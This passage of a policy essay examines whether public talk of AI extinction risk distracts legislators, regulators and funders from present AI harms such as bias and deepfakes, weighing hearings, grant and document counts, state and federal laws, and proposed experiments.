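Parliaments have limited sitting days and regulators have limited staff, regardless of how much the public can worry. Talk of extinction could therefore distract institutions from present harms even if, as Hoes and Gilardi found, it does little to distract individuals. But limited time doesn't show that one AI harm displaces another, because a committee that spends an hour on AI takeover might otherwise have spent it on farm subsidies rather than deepfakes.

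### Four alleged effects of talking about extinction

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reconstructs the institutional distraction claim from articles by its supporters, including Nature's editorial. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, it helps AI companies keep public debate on future risks, and it leads politicians to write bills about future systems.
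2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts from dealing with those harms.

The analysis examines whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would lead anyone to neglect present harms. All three must be true for the argument to hold.

Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, reaching $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and its success could explain both the investment and the alarm about AI. More investment wouldn't necessarily reduce action on present harms, though it could give regulators more harms to deal with if companies release products faster.

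The analysis's response on executives is that academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. This understates how much access the industry had. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses gave about 15 hours of testimony, and the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Still, one hearing was about journalism and another about election deepfakes, so present harms stayed on the agenda. Tobacco and energy executives also had great influence over policy, usually while playing down risks, so AI executives probably didn't need to talk about extinction for policymakers to listen to them.

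The evidence about how companies frame public debate is weaker. The analysis includes the example of Google taking Gemini's image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. But a company that withdraws an embarrassing product could still spend its meetings with ministers discussing the distant future, so minutes of those meetings would be better evidence.

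The claim that talk of extinction distracts politicians from other AI harms has the least support. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models. If talk of extinction had distracted him, he should have done the opposite.

The second premise depends on the assumption that attention and resources are zero-sum. The analysis doubts this but accepts that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about losing control of AI may consider that useless. One of the analysis's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. That is a reason to check the analysis's examples carefully, though the California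 example is hard to dispute.

### The critics' case

In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) describe a "visibility gap" between AI's real consequences and speculative risks. They reviewed 167 papers about the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and sorted the risks and harms into 14 categories. Many of the papers were about bias and discrimination, but the researchers argue that the British AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process in 2023 gave priority to catastrophic risks.

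They have a point about the summit, where three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. But their review counted research papers, not what governments discussed or did, so it measured only one side of the gap. The summit's organisers also said that other international bodies were already working on bias and misinformation. If so, governments may have been dividing the work. Evidence of displacement would be that officials stopped working on bias to work on existential risk, or that a ministry hired people for existential risk whom it would otherwise have hired for bias.

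The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) called wider concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and warned that they "must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities". The committee considered it almost certain that existential risks would not materialise within three years, and highly likely that they would not within ten. It wanted faster action on cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material, disinformation and discrimination.

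The committee also wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, and asked the government's AI Safety Institute to publish warning signs of catastrophe, by which it meant more than 1,000 British deaths and tens of billions in damage. It was therefore asking for more attention to ordinary harms alongside continued work on large disasters.

The committee also listed commercial opportunity among its "immediate priorities". Not everyone who calls extinction a distraction wants more regulation of present harms. The committee cited two witnesses for the view that existential risk was distracting people from more immediate risks, and one was Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. Critics suspect companies of talking about extinction to avoid regulation, but a company could also call extinction a distraction to avoid regulation.

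Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) report a wider complaint about money and people in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*. Many researchers on present harms think the people who fear extinction are better organised, recruit more students and place more allies in influential jobs. Some of those who fear extinction deny that there is any imbalance.

Bristow and colleagues trace much of this dispute to disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control. It also affects what people mean by "distraction". Suppose a government hires ten people to study loss of control and would otherwise have hired nobody. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible will consider their salaries wasted and may call the project a distraction, even though it took nothing from work on bias.

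### Narayanan changes his mind

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, was one of the better-known critics of the focus on extinction. On 30 May 2023, he and two co-authors published a response, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), arguing that the greatest risks of a technology tend to come from the people who control it.

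When Hoes and Gilardi's article appeared in 2025, Narayanan wrote that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument". He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, so the experiments weren't the reason. He distinguished two versions of the argument, one about individual opinions and one about the coalitions of advocates that influence policy, and said that events had not supported the second either. His main example was President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Since then, he said, the AI safety and AI ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

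The order told federal agencies to deal with issues including bias, fraud and job displacement, and required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. An executive order has no length limit, so covering catastrophe need not mean leaving out bias, but the agencies that had to carry it out had limited capacity. Nobody knows what the order would have said about bias if extinction risk had not been in the news that year.

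Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who considers an AI catastrophe a serious danger, replied that concerns about AI "ethics" had instead hurt efforts to address extinction risk. In his view, association with those concerns had made even the word "safety" toxic to the Trump administration and many people in Congress. He thought these people would engage with arguments about extinction if someone could explain them, but that it had become hard to get them to listen.

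This mechanism differs from displacement. The listener has time and worry to spare, but rejects one cause because she associates it with another she dislikes. Mowshowitz's evidence is his impression of Washington, and some events fit it. For example, Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, removing its provisions on dangerous models along with those on bias.

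Britain fits less well. An official had told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the AI Safety Institute would examine "societal harms". In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias. The association with bias evidently did not ruin the case for work on catastrophe. The institute dropped bias and went on studying larger dangers, which is what critics of the extinction debate had feared. But ministers may only have wanted to stay on good terms with the new American administration, so this is weak evidence that talk of extinction caused the change.

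### Grants, documents and committees

Counts of grants and official documents should be more reliable than impressions, but few researchers have made the relevant counts. Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026), in *The Algorithmic Blind Spot*, compared research on reducing algorithmic bias with research on whether AI systems could deserve rights or moral consideration. The second subject is speculative but doesn't concern catastrophe, so the comparison is only an analogy. The rates in the last two rows are calculated from their totals.

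| | Moral status of AI | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 9,694 | 8,769 |
| Different grants | 1,384 | 3,808 |
| Policy documents | 136 | 902 |
| Grants per 100 publications | 14 | 43 |
| Policy documents per 100 publications | 1.4 | 10.3 |

Karthikeyan and Boudourides call it a blind spot that scholars publish about as much on hypothetical harms to machines as on documented harms to people. Per publication, however, research on bias had three times as many grants and more than seven times as many policy documents as research on harms to machines. Funders and officials seem to have given priority to the present harm. Karthikeyan and Boudourides also say their results don't show that attention to one subject displaces attention to the other. The funding figures count grants, not dollars, so a few very large awards could change the comparison.

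*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 U.S. federal documents about AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never passed. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified how fully each document covered 24 types of risk. Security, robustness and governance failures came up more often than most social, economic and environmental risks.

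Few documents covered environmental harm or the devaluation of human work, which supporters of the distraction claim could cite as evidence. But the documents also rarely covered the dangers of many AI systems interacting, one of the more futuristic risks on the list. Security flaws and unreliable software got more coverage, and these are present problems as well as possible routes to catastrophe. The dataset also mostly leaves out general laws that don't mention AI, such as the discrimination laws an employer may break by using biased hiring software.

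AI harms may compete for officials' attention mainly with AI's benefits, rather than with each other. *Regulating AI* (2026) examined the work of AI committees in American states and found that they discussed risks in far less depth than benefits in every sector. The risks they cited included leaks of private data, misuse, overreliance and lost jobs. If a committee gives most of its report to benefits such as better chatbots for public services, advocates concerned about bias and advocates concerned about catastrophe are competing for the remaining space.

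These counts don't test for displacement, because they don't track how an institution's choices change as concern about catastrophe grows. Researchers could start by sorting Hung and colleagues' documents by year and checking whether those on bias became rarer or less detailed after the spring of 2023, when extinction became a prominent subject. They would need the number of documents as well as the shares, for the same reason as with newspaper articles, and would have to allow for the change of president in 2025.

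### Does one law use up the will to pass another?

Politicians might also neglect an AI harm because they have just dealt with a different one. This would be single-action bias applied to politics. The argument would run as follows:

1. Passing a law against one AI harm makes legislators or voters less worried about AI.
2. People who are less worried about AI are less willing to support further laws.
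3. Therefore, passing a law against one AI harm makes laws against others less likely.

The first premise is doubtful for voters, who have not acted themselves and may not have heard of the law. It is more plausible for a senator who voted for the law, but she might stop working on AI for reasons other than relief. One popular law may be enough for her campaign, or the leadership may refuse to give AI another week of debate.

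California and New York both passed laws on deepfakes and went on to regulate the most powerful models, which should seldom happen if the conclusion holds as a strong general rule. A year after Newsom signed the deepfake bills and vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk, he signed a different law that requires large developers to publish their plans for managing such risks and to report serious safety incidents. In 2023, New York outlawed sharing AI-made sexual images without consent, and in December 2025 it enacted its own law on the most powerful models.

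Whether California looks like a case of single-action bias depends on the date chosen. At the end of 2024, the state had enacted laws against deepfakes but its governor had vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk, which seemed to fit the pattern. By the end of 2025, it had also enacted a law on catastrophic risk, which looked like evidence against the bias.

The federal record is more mixed. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Six weeks later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject a moratorium on state AI laws, so senators evidently did not think the Act had solved the problem of AI. But letting states pass laws is much easier than passing a federal one, and Congress did not follow the Act with a comparable law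 on catastrophic risk.

In the European Union, a ban on AI "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes, took effect on 2 December 2026. According to the National Law Review, the amendment that added the ban also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028. The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, before the ban was part of the package, so the ban can't have prompted the proposal. But the ban was popular, and it may have made a delay in addressing bias easier to accept.

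These cases show that passing one AI law doesn't always prevent the next. They can't show whether the first law made the second less likely, because the places that pass one AI law differ from those that pass none. Suppose 20 American states are keen to regulate AI and 30 are reluctant. Without a deepfake law, a keen state has a 60% chance of passing a frontier law and a reluctant state has a 5% chance. Passing a deepfake law cuts each chance by a quarter, to 45% and 3.75%. If 18 keen states and six reluctant ones have deepfake laws, about 35% of the states with such a law will also pass a frontier law, compared with 9% of the others. Deepfake laws would seem to encourage frontier laws, even though in this example they make a frontier law less likely in every state that passes one.

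Economists often avoid this type of problem by comparing places where a bill narrowly passed with places where it narrowly failed. That would be difficult here because laws against sexual deepfakes are so popular that few votes are close. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act by 409 to 2.

An experiment could test the idea more directly. Many people don't know that their state has a deepfake law, so telling them about it would have some of the same effect as news of its passage. Researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of a large sample about the law and the other half about a new law on road repairs. Both groups would then rate their worry about deepfakes and about catastrophe, and say whether they supported a frontier AI bill. If single-action bias is at work, the first group will be less worried and less supportive. If support fell but worry didn't, the reason might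 be that people thought legislators had done their share or had more urgent work. A third group could be told about the deepfake law and how many deepfakes it fails to stop, to check whether the first group was overestimating its protection.

Researchers should test legislators as well as voters, because legislators pass the laws. A campaign group could ask 3,600 state legislators to co-sponsor a bill on frontier AI, and begin a random half of its letters by praising the deepfake law that their state had already passed. If 5% of the legislators who got letters without the praise agreed to co-sponsor, the experiment would have a better than 80% chance of detecting a fall to 3% among the rest. Legislators could spoil the result by comparing letters, and a reminder of an old law is weaker than the experience of passing a new one, but the experiment would measure a real political act instead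 of a survey answer.

### Campaigns that join harms

Advocates can also try to avoid competition by asking for one law that appeals to people with different fears. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw AI far more capable than humans, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal AI department. Sanders had campaigned on jobs, warning in 2025 that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American workers within a decade.

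A pause in developing more capable AI models could attract both people who fear losing their jobs and people who fear extinction, because such models might cause both. It would do much less about bias in software that employers already use or deepfakes that anyone can make with existing tools. A new department could work on those problems, but its staff would have to choose which harms to work on.

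The campaign may also have to choose which part of its programme to pass first. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI systems that build better AI systems, as a priority for the next Congress. That part of the programme mostly addresses loss of control. A joint campaign can postpone competition between harms until its leaders have to make such a choice.

Campaigns for the November 2026 midterm elections linked harms more loosely. The law firm WilmerHale reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Extinction is not on that list, which fits the results of message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues. Transformer judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that groups campaigning for AI safety did well and strong AI legislation had become much more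 likely.

A law on catastrophe can become more likely even if nobody becomes more afraid of catastrophe. Suppose that in a legislature of 100 members, 30 will vote for an AI bill only if it protects jobs, 15 only if it protects children and 10 only if it deals with catastrophe. A bill that does all three gets 55 votes, which is a majority. Opinion polls would show no spread of concern, because the members have only traded votes.

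Adding another harm to a bill can also lose votes, as Mowshowitz worries. If a section on bias would win five new members but drive away ten, the bill falls to 50 votes and fails. Its sponsors would then drop bias to save the rest. Bias would be displaced because ten members were hostile to it, even though there was no shortage of worry or time. The same could happen to a section on catastrophe in a legislature where many members consider catastrophe science fiction.

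A candidate who wins an election by promising lower electricity bills also has a duty to act on them. She may spend her first year on data centres and never turn to frontier models. She would be keeping her promise, but voters who joined the campaign because they feared human extinction would have helped elect someone with other priorities.

### Shared measures and rival ones

How much AI harms compete for political action depends heavily on the policy. Bristow and colleagues find that people who work on present harms and people who work on catastrophe support many of the same policies. Both groups want strong regulation, impact assessments and more accountability for companies. Both also fear that design flaws will become harder to correct once the technology is established.

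A single independent audit can address two different AI harms. An auditor with access to a model can test both whether it rejects job applicants because of their surnames and whether it helps people make biological weapons. Suppose it takes 20 staff-weeks to arrange access and build the testing tools, and 10 more to test for each harm. Two separate audits would take 60 staff-weeks, while a joint one would take 40. Sharing the work therefore reduces the competition between the two harms, but an auditor with only 30 staff-weeks can still test for just one.

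A rule requiring companies to report serious incidents works similarly, as long as the definition of an incident includes ordinary harms. If it covers only events that kill dozens of people, regulators will learn nothing from the reports about wrongful arrests. Advocates focused on present harms therefore have reason to care how laws on catastrophe are worded, and could get much of what they want by widening the definition of an incident.

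Other measures compete more directly for money and expertise. A grant for research on controlling superhuman AI can't also fund a study of discrimination in lending, and an expert in biological weapons can't easily switch to checking welfare software. Competition for legislative time is less direct, because a committee can address several harms in one bill, although it can hold only one hearing at a time. Even so, a legislature that takes AI more seriously can increase the budget for work on all these harms.

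A measure against one harm sometimes makes another worse. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee noted that openly available models are easy to copy and misuse, while closed ones can concentrate power in a few companies. Restricting open models might therefore reduce the risk of a disaster but strengthen the firms that critics of AI already consider too powerful. A larger budget would not resolve this conflict, because legislators would still have to decide which danger they would rather accept.
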